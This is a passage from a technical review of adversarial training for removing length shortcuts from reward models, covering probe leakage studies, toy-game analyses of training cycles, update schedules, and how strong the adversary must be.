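| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.4 |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the fresh probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only 16% in the gender row. The adversary's accuracy did not reflect this difference. It was closer to 50% in the gender row, which if anything would suggest that training had removed more of the information there.

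Unlike these attributes, a shortcut in a reward model also predicts the label. Elazar and Goldberg also tested that case by skewing the training tweets so that race predicted sentiment. They trained and tested the fresh probe on balanced tweets, so it could not predict race from sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5% on the ordinary encoder and 60.6% on the adversarially trained one. Leakage after adversarial training was therefore 10.6 points above chance, compared with 6.0 when race and sentiment were unrelated.

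They tried many remedies: wider and deeper adversaries, several adversaries at once, different values of λ, dropout, resetting the adversary's weights at intervals, and giving the adversary a head start. Some reduced leakage, but none eliminated it. The best result for race in the balanced sentiment task was 54.8%, with five adversaries.

Some of the remaining information seems to have come from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes and compared the tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly with the tweets on which they split evenly. The words found only in the first group were significantly rarer. A rare word appears in few training batches, so the encoder gets few updates that would make that word less revealing. An unusual form of flattery could survive in a reward model for the same reason, though nobody has checked.

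### Did the probe find a real pattern?

A fresh probe can also succeed merely by learning coincidences in one dataset. Elazar and Goldberg partly ruled this out for race. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe's accuracy was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested the age and gender results more strictly in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They trained probes on the original collection of tweets, then applied them to tweets by held-out authors from that collection and to text from other sources.

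| Test data | Age, ordinary (%) | Age, adversarial (%) | Gender, ordinary (%) | Gender, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweets from a crowdsourced dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

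Most of the probes' advantage disappeared outside the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on patterns specific to that sample, which would not bias the classifier's decisions on new text. Probes on the ordinary encoders also lost most of their advantage, so those encoders may not have contained much general age or gender information to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well adversarial training removes such information, and Barrett and colleagues call their findings "orthogonal" to the original claim that adversarial debiasing sometimes fails.

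Their test is also incomplete because they applied the old probes to the new text without training new ones on it. An encoder may represent hotel reviews differently from tweets, so a probe trained on tweets could fail on reviews even if one trained on reviews would succeed. They also did not retest race, the attribute with the strongest leakage in the original study.

So the 2018 warning about trusting the adversary's accuracy still holds, but it is uncertain how much age and gender information survived. Coincidence is less of a worry for length in a reward model, because a token count means the same thing in every dataset. The hidden states may still encode length differently for different kinds of prompt, so a length probe should also be tested on responses from a source it wasn't trained on.

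### Later tests on other networks

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same problem in images, text and medical records. As in the 2018 study, they gave the fresh probe the same architecture as the adversary. One of their networks classified faces by gender, and adversarial training was meant to remove information about which of 500 people was shown. The probe identified 33.7% of faces from ordinary hidden states and 30.2% after adversarial training, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Adversarial training worked better on photographs of places, where the probe's accuracy on the exact type of scene fell from 31.0% to 12.6%, still well above the 1.4% expected from guessing.

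They then developed a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring:

1. Train a separate network to predict the attribute directly from the original inputs.
2. Learn a transformation that takes the censored hidden states as input and approximates the separate network's hidden states for the same examples.
3. Train a probe on the transformed states.

De-censoring raised accuracy from 30.2% to 40.4% on identity and from 12.6% to 19.7% on scene type. The identity result is higher than the 33.7% that the simpler probe got from uncensored hidden states. At test time, the transformation receives only the censored states, so it can't add information about who is in the picture. The simpler probe must have missed information that the censored states still contained. So a fresh probe can underestimate leakage too, although on the medical records de-censoring gained only half a point.

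*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between an adversary and a fresh probe. It tests six methods that alter motion-sensor data before someone shares it, with the aim of hiding a person's gender and identity while keeping their activity recognisable. Scores are on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100 is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered data.

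| Method | Gender, own adversary | Gender, fresh probe | Identity, own adversary | Identity, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 37.3 |
| GAP | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| MSDA | 0.0 | 65.4 | 5.9 | 46.6 |
| BDQ | 18.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 30.8 |
| PPDAR | 0.2 | 65.7 | 0.9 | 49.8 |
| MaSS | 1.3 | 65.1 | 1.2 | 49.8 |

The two methods whose own adversaries were best at predicting gender, ADV and BDQ, leaked the least to a fresh probe. This may be because an adversary gives the other network a useful signal about what to remove only while it can still predict something. But six methods are too few to establish this, and the results for ADV and BDQ varied a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues were also arguing for a rival method without an adversary, which scored 0 on both attributes under the same attack. Altered sensor data can probably hold more leftover information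 than a vector of hidden states, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to reward models.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where information remained after adversarial training appeared to remove it. The network predicts a mouse's age from gene expression, while an adversary tries to read sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset from a 60-number representation. At every training step, the adversary got five updates and the encoder got two against it, followed by an update for age prediction. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as it should when an encoder removes information. Yet a logistic regression still recovered the attributes better than the same model trained on shuffled labels. A weak adversary can't explain this result, because logistic regression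 is a simpler model than the adversary.

Leakage mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose. Some of the leakage may also come from how Paul and colleagues chose which version of the network to probe. They kept the version with the lowest error on age, but leakage was not necessarily low at that point in training.

Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, trained skin-lesion classifiers with gradient reversal so that their 16-number representations would not reveal which of two image collections a picture came from. Three types of newly trained probe still separated the collections, scoring 0.72 to 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Eight standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images, which do not learn from examples labelled by collection, mostly scored about 0.4. With only those methods, Tran would have seen no sign that the information remained.

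### Two cases where fresh probes failed

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built the network most like a reward model, a summariser for hospital notes based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They attached a linear adversary to the hidden state of the last prompt token and trained it to predict the patient's recorded race. The five groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. At their chosen stopping point, a newly trained linear probe was 20.3% accurate and a two-layer probe 20.6%, neither distinguishable from guessing.

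That is the best result for gradient reversal in any of these studies, but it did not last. There was also little to remove, because the linear probe had reached only 23.0% accuracy on the control summariser, which was trained without an adversary. When training continued from step 1,200 to step 2,000, accuracy rose again to 22.7% for the linear probe and 22.8% for the other probe. By then, the linear probe's accuracy was not much below the control's at any of the five adversarial weights, even though the largest weight halved the summaries' overlap with human-written ones.

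The result also held only for the hidden state the adversary was attached to. When Liu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the prompt tokens, a linear probe recovered race about 32% of the time, roughly as often as before adversarial training. Attaching an adversary to the average instead lowered this only to 30.8%. Many reward models compute the score from the last token's hidden state, so an adversary attached there could leave length recoverable from other hidden states.

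*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports a more general success. It trains image features so that an attacker can't reconstruct the picture, and two attackers not used in training also failed. One of those failures is weak evidence, because that attacker reconstructed pictures poorly even from unprotected features. The paper points out that, by the data-processing inequality, removing information defends against every attacker. But the failure of two attackers doesn't show how much information is left.

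### Why an adversary at chance proves so little

The amount of information that hidden states carry about a shortcut has a standard measure, mutual information. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the shortcut that a perfect predictor would get from seeing the hidden states. Write H for the hidden states, b for the shortcut label, entropy(b) for the uncertainty before seeing H, and CE for the adversary's average cross-entropy loss. Then

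I(H;b) = entropy(b) − CE + gap

The gap is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the correct probabilities of b given H and the probabilities that the adversary assigns. It is never negative, so

I(H;b) ≥ entropy(b) − CE

The adversary's loss thus gives only a lower bound on the information, as Chen and colleagues prove for the privacy methods they tested. For example, a length label that is "longer" half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an adversary that always gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69. The lower bound on the mutual information is then zero, which holds for any encoder. The real value could be anything from zero to 0.69, and at 0.69 the hidden states reveal the label completely.

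Adversarial training makes the encoder increase CE. The equation shows that it can do this by removing information or by widening the gap, so that the information stays but the adversary predicts the shortcut poorly from it. The objective does not distinguish between these outcomes.

A fresh probe's loss also gives a lower bound on the information, but a tighter one. An accuracy of 56% on an evenly split label implies at least 0.01 bits of information out of a possible 1, and a better probe might find more. So a probe can prove leakage but can't rule it out, and a failed probe is stronger evidence against leakage when the probe is better.

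The estimate in DIR, which Li and colleagues intended as an upper bound, has the same problem. It is zero whenever the classifier does no better than chance, even if a better classifier could predict length perfectly.

Even a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary does better, mainly because the probe trains on a frozen encoder, while the adversary trains on one that changes at every step, in whatever direction most increases the adversary's current loss. Suppose one hidden unit stores u when the chosen response is longer and −u when it is shorter, and the adversary has learned to predict "longer" when the value is positive. If the encoder's next update takes u from 0.3 to −0.3, the adversary goes from always right to always wrong, though the unit is exactly as informative as before. A fresh probe could learn to identify the longer response perfectly from either version.

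In a network with many units, some cues may have flipped since the adversary last adjusted while others have not. The adversary's correct and incorrect answers can then balance out, leaving its accuracy near 50% even at a single moment. The adversary's accuracy in the 2018 sentiment experiment fluctuated around 50%, which fits this account, but the same would happen if there were no information left for the adversary to use.

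Training on the main task can also keep shortcut information in the encoder. Paul and colleagues note that an encoder can't be both fully invariant to an attribute and optimally accurate when the attribute and the target are statistically dependent. This dependence is normal for reward models, since a shortcut predicts preference.

### When leakage matters for a reward model

In the privacy studies, the leak itself is the harm, because someone could learn a patient's race from a stored vector. Response length isn't private, because anyone with the response can count its words. Leakage from a reward model's hidden states is harmful only if it affects the score, either now or after more training.

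The reward head does not have to use everything the encoder stores. Fein and colleagues applied a linear correction to a finished reward model, an older one with a strong length bias, and cut the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, treats storage and use separately during training. Its representations still contain some sensitive information, which stronger attackers recover better, so a separate loss discourages the classifier from relying on it.

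If the head uses the leaked information, even a leak as small as the one in the 2018 sentiment experiment would matter. For an evenly split attribute, 56% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.12 between prediction and truth if errors are equally common in both directions. In the toy model, a score with that correlation with length would make best-of-100 select responses 0.30 standard deviations longer than average.

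The standard setup does little to stop the head from using what remains, because the head learns only from the preference loss. If adversarial training has shrunk the unit that stores length to a tenth of its original size, the head can restore the full effect by giving that unit ten times the weight. Under plain gradient descent, the length bias would initially grow 100 times more slowly than it would from the original unit, because the head's gradient is ten times smaller and each change in its weight has a tenth of the effect on the score. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients to a similar size, it would grow only about ten times more slowly. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would counteract this growth but might not stop it.

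During further fine-tuning, the head, and often the encoder too, can pick up the shortcut again. Song and Shmatikov tested something similar by applying adversarial training to the last hidden layer of a face classifier, then adding new layers and fine-tuning on a small set of faces labelled with names. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher than training a new network from scratch when they started from the adversarially trained layer, and 5.1 points higher when they started from the layer before it. At best, the adversary had removed the features useful for recognising people from one layer, and the earlier layers still had such features.

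Developers who freeze a debiased reward model and train a policy against it only need the score to be free of the shortcut. If they plan to update the reward model with new comparisons, it also matters whether the encoder still stores length information, because the new data will probably favour longer responses too and could teach the model to use that information again.

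## Why does training cycle, and which update schedules settle it?

Adversarial training can cycle because each network adjusts to the other while the other is changing. For example, the adversary learns that high scores go with long answers, and training against it pushes the reward model to penalise length. The adversary then learns that high scores go with short answers, and the reward model goes back to favouring long ones. Most research on this cycling concerns image generators and image classifiers. No published study appears to compare update schedules on a reward model, so the evidence for any particular schedule comes from calculations and from results on other networks.

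### A cycle with two numbers

Take the toy score r = q + wℓ and let the adversary predict length by multiplying the score by a number a. Suppose its payoff is the covariance between that prediction and the true length. The covariance of score and length is w, so the payoff is a·w. The adversary increases this payoff and the reward model reduces it. Leave out the preference loss for now. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time,

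w_new = w − ηa and a_new = a + ηw

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

w_new² + a_new² = (1 + η²)(w² + a²)

The only resting point is w = a = 0, and every step moves the pair further away from it. Starting from w = 1 and a = 0 with η = 0.1, the pair is 1.64 from zero after 100 steps. One full turn takes about 63 steps. The last two columns give the effect on best-of-100, in standard deviations, when σ² = 1.

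| Step | w | a | Length of the selected response | Quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | −0.06 | 2.51 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | −1.91 | 1.63 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | −0.09 | 2.51 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 2.02 | 1.48 |

At step 16 the reward model looks debiased. Length explains less than 0.1% of the variance in the score, and best-of-100 selects almost purely on quality. But a is near its peak, so w is changing at close to its fastest rate, and by step 32 the reward model penalises length more heavily than it rewarded length at the start.

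Only about 6% of checkpoints in this run have a w between −0.1 and 0.1. A developer who saves them all and keeps the one with the length correlation closest to zero will pick one of these, even though training is still cycling. The signed correlation over many checkpoints would show the swing, including the change of sign that absolute values hide.

Taking turns stops the growth but not the cycle. If the reward model moves first and the adversary then responds to the new w, each round leaves this quantity exactly unchanged:

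w² + a² − ηaw

From the same start, the distance from zero stays between 0.98 and 1.03 forever, and w still swings between about 1 and −1.

These results are known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to one parameter on each side, which gives nearly the same game. It proves that simultaneous steps spiral outward at any learning rate and that infinitely small steps would follow a circle. Lowering the learning rate can therefore slow the outward spiral but can't make this game settle.

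### What damps the swing

An adversary trained on squared error behaves better. Its error in predicting length is 1 − 2aw + a²(w² + σ²), so its payoff, the reduction in error compared with always guessing the mean, is

2aw − a²(w² + σ²)

The new term penalises large predictions. Near zero, simultaneous steps become

w_new = w − 2ηa and a_new = a + 2ηw − 2ησ²a

The determinant of this update is 1 − 2ησ² + 4η². Each step multiplies the size of the swing by the square root of the determinant, as long as σ² is below 2 and the pair is still rotating. The swing shrinks if σ² is greater than 2η, but a σ² above roughly 1/η makes the adversary's own steps overshoot. With σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, the swing halves about every 8 steps.

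Here σ² is the variance of quality in the score. Quality damps the cycle because it acts as noise for the adversary. When a is large, differences in quality cause large errors in the adversary's prediction of length, and these errors pull a back towards zero when w is small. An adversary that reads hidden states may not have this damping. If one hidden unit stores only length, σ² is zero for that unit, and simultaneous steps near zero spiral outward again.

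Adding noise to the adversary's input supplies the missing variance. Mescheder and colleagues proved that their two-parameter game converges at small enough learning rates with either this noise or a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. For a linear adversary, that penalty is ordinary weight decay on *a*. On full-sized image generators, training was stable with the penalty but quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output without it. CausalRM also adds random noise to its representation during training, which may damp its cycle, but nobody has tested this.

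The preference loss also damps the cycling. Its curvature in w, κ, is how quickly its slope changes as w moves. With the undamped payoff a·w, simultaneous steps converge if κ is greater than ηλ. When all scores are equal and lengths are independent with variance 1, κ is about 0.5. It falls to about 0.18 once the reward model gives every chosen response a probability of 0.9, so the damping weakens as the reward model becomes more confident. A larger λ can also cancel the damping. At η = 0.1, the condition holds at both values of κ when λ = 1 and at neither when λ = 10.

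The preference loss also moves the resting point. If chosen responses are 0.5 standard deviations longer on average, the loss has slope −0.25 at w = 0, which pushes w up. To keep w at zero, a must stay at 0.25/λ. An adversary that predicts nothing would let the shortcut back in. A squared-error adversary can't maintain the opposing pressure needed at exactly w = 0, so the choice of adversary loss affects both where training ends and whether it settles.

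### Simultaneous steps and alternating steps

The table gives the factor by which the swing grows or shrinks over 100 encoder steps under each schedule. All schedules use η = 0.1 unless stated otherwise. The undamped game has payoff a·w. The weakly damped game has a squared-error adversary with σ² = 0.1, which is too small for simultaneous steps to converge. Neither game includes a preference loss, and the damped figures apply near zero.

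| Schedule | Undamped game | Weakly damped game | Encoder gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 2.69 | 1 |
| Simultaneous, encoder's rate cut to 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Alternating, one step each | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Alternating, blocks of 8 steps | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Five adversary steps, then one encoder step | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.05 | 2 |
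| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2 |

Simultaneous gradient reversal is the simplest schedule, since a single forward and backward pass updates everything. Its weakness is the limit it puts on the learning rate. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal as a game between three players: the encoder, the head and the adversary. Near a resting point, the motion has a rate of decay d and a rate of rotation b. If rotation dominates, simultaneous steps settle only when

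η < 2d/(b² − d²)

For the weakly damped toy game, this is almost the same as requiring σ² to exceed 2η. In one of the paper's examples, d is 3 and b is about 99, so the formula gives a learning-rate limit of about 0.0006 (the paper prints 0.0062). Ordinary training has no such rotation, so a learning rate that works well without an adversary may be far too high with one.

Alternating steps remove this limit in the toy game. The determinant becomes 1 − 2ησ², which is below 1 for any positive σ², so even weak damping is enough. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved a more general version of this result for games in which each side's objective is curved enough to have a single best choice. The number of steps needed depends on how uneven the curvature is for each player and how strongly the players affect each other compared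 with that curvature. If these three ratios are 10, 10 and 100, the leading terms in their formulas are about 10,000 for simultaneous steps and 650 for alternating ones. The theorems leave out constant factors, and real networks don't meet the curvature assumption, so only the direction of the difference carries over.

Alternating updates adds almost no computation to reward model training if the adversary updates first. The encoder processes the batch once, the adversary updates on the resulting hidden states, and the encoder's gradient then passes through the updated adversary. The encoder hasn't changed in between, so it doesn't need to run again. DIR updates in this order.

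In the table, blocks of several steps each, as in FiMi-RM, damp the swing just as well per step, but each side moves further before the other responds. In the undamped game with η = 0.1, blocks longer than 20 steps make each side overshoot so far that the swing grows. Blocks also leave fewer chances to correct an overshoot. Zhao and colleagues made one pass through 30,000 pairs in batches of 16, or about 1,875 steps, enough for at most 117 rounds of two 8-step blocks. If a swing were still under way at the end of such a run, the final bias would depend on when training stopped.

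### More adversary steps, or a slower encoder

In the undamped game, giving the adversary several steps for each encoder step doesn't stop the cycling, although this is the usual remedy for an adversary that lags behind. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the pair keeps circling for any number of steps per side, unless the product of the step counts is large enough to make the motion diverge. With five adversary steps per encoder step, a full cycle takes 28 rounds instead of 63.

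With damping, taking more adversary steps per encoder step helps a great deal. When the updates alternate, each adversary step multiplies the square of the swing by 1 − 2ησ², so the amount of shrinkage depends on the total number of adversary steps. Over 100 encoder steps, five adversary steps per encoder step shrink the swing to 0.6% of its original size, while one shrinks it to 36%.

The extra steps take a lot of compute when the adversary is a large network. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) trains image generators with several discriminator updates per generator update to keep the discriminator close to its best response. The paper reports that each pass through the data takes about 4.8 times as long as ordinary training for its largest model, and attributes this to the added discriminator and its associated computations. In DIR, the adversary is a two-layer classifier on stored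 hidden states, so its extra steps take very little compute compared with one pass through an 8-billion-parameter encoder.

Repeated steps on a single batch can instead lead the adversary to fit coincidences in that batch. In a related problem, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward by training a discriminator to separate expert reasoning from a policy's own. It warns that a single discriminator update per policy step gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. Its remedies are several updates, a limit on the size of the reward, and buffers that mix earlier examples with current ones. For debiasing, a buffer would hold hidden states from earlier versions of the encoder. It should be short compared with the cycle, because in the undamped game, training the adversary on a running average of past values of w delays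 its response and enlarges the swing.

In the limit of endless adversary steps, the cycle disappears. A linear adversary with squared error has an exact best response, a = w/(w² + σ²), and substituting it into the payoff gives

w²/(w² + σ²)

This is the share of the variance in length that a linear probe explains. Training the reward model is then an ordinary minimisation problem with a fixed objective. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) removes bias from a model's prediction errors with a linear adversary of this kind, whose best weights come from a least-squares formula.

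The formula is easy to apply to a single score but harder to apply to hidden states. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so least squares on a batch of 64 pairs could fit almost any length labels perfectly. Estimating the weights properly would take thousands of examples, all encoded by the same version of the encoder.

Slowing the encoder can replace extra adversary steps. If the encoder's learning rate is η_w and the adversary's is η_a, simultaneous steps in the squared-error game converge when σ² is greater than 2η_w. This condition doesn't depend on η_a, as long as the adversary's steps aren't too large. In the weakly damped game, cutting the encoder's rate from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the oscillations shrink instead of grow, but the encoder also removes the shortcut more slowly.

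Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that GANs with a fast discriminator and a slow generator converge to a point where neither can improve by a small change. The same scheme produced better images in their experiments. They note that with equal time scales, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and this neighbourhood may be very large.

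The theorem assumes that the discriminator settles on a stable best response when the generator is held fixed. The undamped game violates this assumption because a grows without limit when w is fixed at any positive number. This explains why Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates didn't help in their two-parameter game. The two papers agree once damping is added, which Heusel and colleagues suggest doing with weight decay.

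The theorem also requires the ratio between the two learning rates to grow without limit, so a fixed ratio doesn't satisfy it. DIR starts with a ratio of 500, but Heusel and colleagues caution that learning rates don't directly determine how much one network disturbs the other. A tiny rate applied to billions of parameters can still change the hidden states a lot, so the change in hidden states per step is a better guide than the ratio.

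### Ramping up λ and restarting the adversary

Many systems start with a small adversarial weight, λ, and raise it during training. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026), which classifies events in a particle detector, raises λ linearly to 1.5 so that the network can learn useful features before the adversary has its full effect. To stabilise training, it also limits how sharply the adversary's output can change with its input.

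In the squared-error game, λ multiplies the encoder's learning rate, so simultaneous steps converge if σ² is greater than 2ηλ. Ramping up λ keeps the early steps stable and gives the adversary a head start, but if the maximum λ is too high, it only delays the cycle. The usual reason for a ramp is also weaker for reward models, because their encoders already have useful features from pretraining. During the delay, the preference loss can also strengthen the shortcut.

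Some schedules instead lower λ during training. Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of Generalization to Unseen Audio Generation Models*, used a weight of 1.0 for 5 epochs and 0.1 for the remaining 15. Lowering λ reduces the cycling, but in the toy game with a preference loss it also raises the value of a that keeps w at zero from 0.25 to 2.5. Until a reaches 2.5, the preference loss pushes the shortcut back into the score.

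Restarting the adversary means resetting its weights and training it again. In the undamped game, the effect depends entirely on timing. A reset sets a to zero and leaves w unchanged, so the size of the swing falls to the current size of w. With simultaneous steps at η = 0.1, resetting every 16 steps (a quarter of a turn) cuts the swing to 3% of its previous size each time. Resetting every 63 steps achieves nothing, because a is already close to zero. Nobody knows the length of the cycle in a real network in advance, and several cycles may run at once, so irregular intervals are safer than fixed ones.

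A reset adversary initially puts no pressure on the encoder, so if the encoder keeps training on the preference loss, w rises again until the adversary is retrained. The encoder should therefore stay frozen while the new adversary trains.

Restarts can also help when an adversary gets stuck. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial training to break a language model's weights into interpretable parts. Its adversary is a set of adjustable values, not a network, and takes three steps per batch. The paper keeps the same adversary from batch to batch because this takes less compute, but notes that it might get stuck in a poor solution where its loss becomes useless. Evaluation therefore starts a new adversary and gives it more steps. For a debiased reward model, the equivalent is to periodically train a new adversary from scratch and compare it with the old one. If the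 new one predicts length much better, the old one has stopped being useful.

Restarts didn't eliminate leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's study of tweets, but they could still stop training from cycling, since training can settle while the encoder still leaks information.

In the most relevant comparison on large language models, long phases with a retrained classifier reportedly worked better than simultaneous gradient reversal. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tried to stop models such as Llama 3.1 8B from representing requests for unwanted knowledge differently from ordinary requests. They train a classifier on the hidden states until it converges, freeze it, train the language model against it, and retrain the classifier before the next round. They report that gradient reversal "works less well" but give no figures.

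Their explanation is that gradient reversal gives the wrong gradient sizes. When the classifier easily identifies a hidden state, the gradient is small, although that state most needs to change. This can't be the whole reason, because their own loss also gives a small gradient in that case. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the gradient at its output has size 1 − p under reversal with cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under their loss. At p = 0.99, these are 0.0100 and 0.0099.

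Reversal and Easley and Farquhar's loss differ most when the classifier is already wrong. At p = 0.01, reversal pushes with a force of 0.99 and their loss with 0.0099. Reversal thus keeps driving hidden states after the classifier is fooled, and this kind of overshoot feeds a cycle. So the advantage that Easley and Farquhar saw may come from the loss, the phases or both.

Training the classifier and encoder in separate phases also has drawbacks. Training the classifier to convergence takes many freshly encoded examples every round, and the encoder then trains against a fixed classifier, which it can evade without removing the information the classifier was trained to detect.

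### Extragradient and higher-order solvers

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients at the new point, and applies them from the old one, so each side responds to where the other is about to be. In the undamped game, one such step multiplies w² + a² by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is below 1. With η = 0.1, the swing shrinks to 61% of its original size after 100 steps. Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation needed to train a reward model. Lee and colleagues prove that a related method, Alex-GDA, converges on games like a·w with no more gradients per step than ordinary alternation. It alternates the updates and takes each gradient at a point extrapolated from the recent path.

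Runge–Kutta methods, which were developed to solve differential equations numerically, average gradients from several points to follow the ideal continuous path more closely. In the undamped game this path is a circle, so these methods circle too. They help when the ideal path leads inward but the errors of simultaneous steps push training outward. In the weakly damped game, for example, the second-order method shrinks the swing to 37% of its starting size over 100 steps, while simultaneous steps make it 2.7 times larger. Plain alternation does just as well there with half the computation.

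Acuna and colleagues tested such solvers on image classifiers trained with gradient reversal. On VisDA, where a network trained on synthetic images must recognise real ones, the second-order solver reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a carefully tuned standard optimiser. With a newer adversarial method, the solver reached 76.4% after 10,500 steps, compared with 72.9% after 29,500. Each step took less than twice as long, so the shorter run probably saved time. The solver runs used a higher learning rate, which the solver is designed to allow.

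Extragradient did worst in their comparison on handwritten digits, although it does best in the undamped toy game. It failed to train at learning rates above 0.006 and trained slowly at lower ones. In the toy game, extragradient is stable only if the learning rate times the rate of rotation is below about 1. Rotation may be much faster when training a real network, which could explain the failure at higher learning rates.

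Of the standard optimisers in the digits experiments, plain gradient descent was the most stable and Adam the least, diverging at learning rates above 0.001. Developers usually fine-tune language models with a form of Adam, though at much lower rates, so results derived for plain gradient descent may not apply to reward models. But Heusel and colleagues extended their convergence proof to Adam, assuming that the typical size of the gradients stays constant.

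Acuna and colleagues didn't compare the solvers to alternating updates or extra adversary steps, which take less compute for a reward model. They also measured accuracy on new images rather than how much information a newly trained probe could recover.

### Settling without removing the shortcut

An update schedule can stop training from cycling without removing the targeted information, as happened with the mouse-age network of Paul and colleagues. In the hospital-note summariser of Liu and colleagues, race became detectable again with further training. That could be part of a cycle, but one return isn't enough to tell a cycle from slow relearning.

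The audio study by Okamoto and colleagues is the closest of these tests to reward modeling, because its network predicts human ratings of how well a generated sound matches a text. The shortcut was the identity of the system that generated the sound. The team trained on two sets of four systems each and attached the adversary in two ways. They then trained a new classifier to identify the system from the frozen audio representations, a task where guessing would be about 25% accurate.

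| Training set | No adversary (%) | Adversary on the score predictor (%) | Adversary on the audio encoder only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.8 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
| B | 94.2 | 83.5 | 95.2 |

Accuracy fell in only one of the four settings. The same configuration and schedule reduced leakage on set B but increased it slightly on set A. Predictions for sounds from unseen systems improved a little in both cases, with the rank correlation rising from 0.144 to 0.161 when training on set A and from 0.210 to 0.241 when training on set B. Okamoto and colleagues chose the checkpoint that best predicted ratings on held-out data, and don't report how leakage changed from epoch to epoch. The higher leakage on set A could therefore come from a checkpoint at a high-leakage point in a cycle, an adversary too weak to find the information, or the reduction in λ after epoch 5.

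## How strong does the adversary have to be?

The adversary has to detect every form of the shortcut that later parts of the system can use. A linear adversary can be too weak for this, even though most reward models compute the score from the hidden states with only a linear head. It can rule out any correlation between length and score, but best-of-n can favour long answers even when that correlation is zero. CausalRM's adversary is linear and DIR's has two layers. Nobody appears to have compared adversaries of different strengths on a reward model, so the evidence comes from calculations and other networks.

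### A shortcut that a linear adversary misses

Suppose the encoder stores length in two hidden units, x₁ and x₂, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. The two units have the same sign for short responses and opposite signs for long ones. Length is then the exclusive-or of the two units, so the two together determine it, but either one alone gives no information about it.

A linear adversary uses a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ to estimate the probability that a response is long. Long responses are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and short ones are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both groups average (0, 0). With cross-entropy loss, the best weights are both zero, and the adversary gives every response a 50% chance of being long. A two-layer network can compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is 2 for long responses and 0 for short ones, so it can classify every response correctly.

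The adversary's 50% accuracy depends on the loss function. A straight line can separate one of the four points from the other three and classify 75% of responses correctly, but cross-entropy training doesn't converge to such a line because the errors on the remaining 25% would raise the loss more than the correct answers would lower it. Once the adversary's weights are zero, it sends no gradient to the encoder, so training doesn't remove the length information stored there.

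The linear head can still use the length information. If the score is x₁ + x₂, long responses always score 0, while short ones score 2 or −2. Both groups average 0, so the score has zero correlation with length. But when half of the responses are long, best-of-8 selects a short one about 90% of the time, because at least one of the eight usually scores 2.

### What a linear adversary can certify

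*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines when every linear adversary fails. Hidden states "linearly guard" an attribute if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the hidden states have the same mean in every class, or equivalently, if every hidden unit has zero covariance with the attribute.

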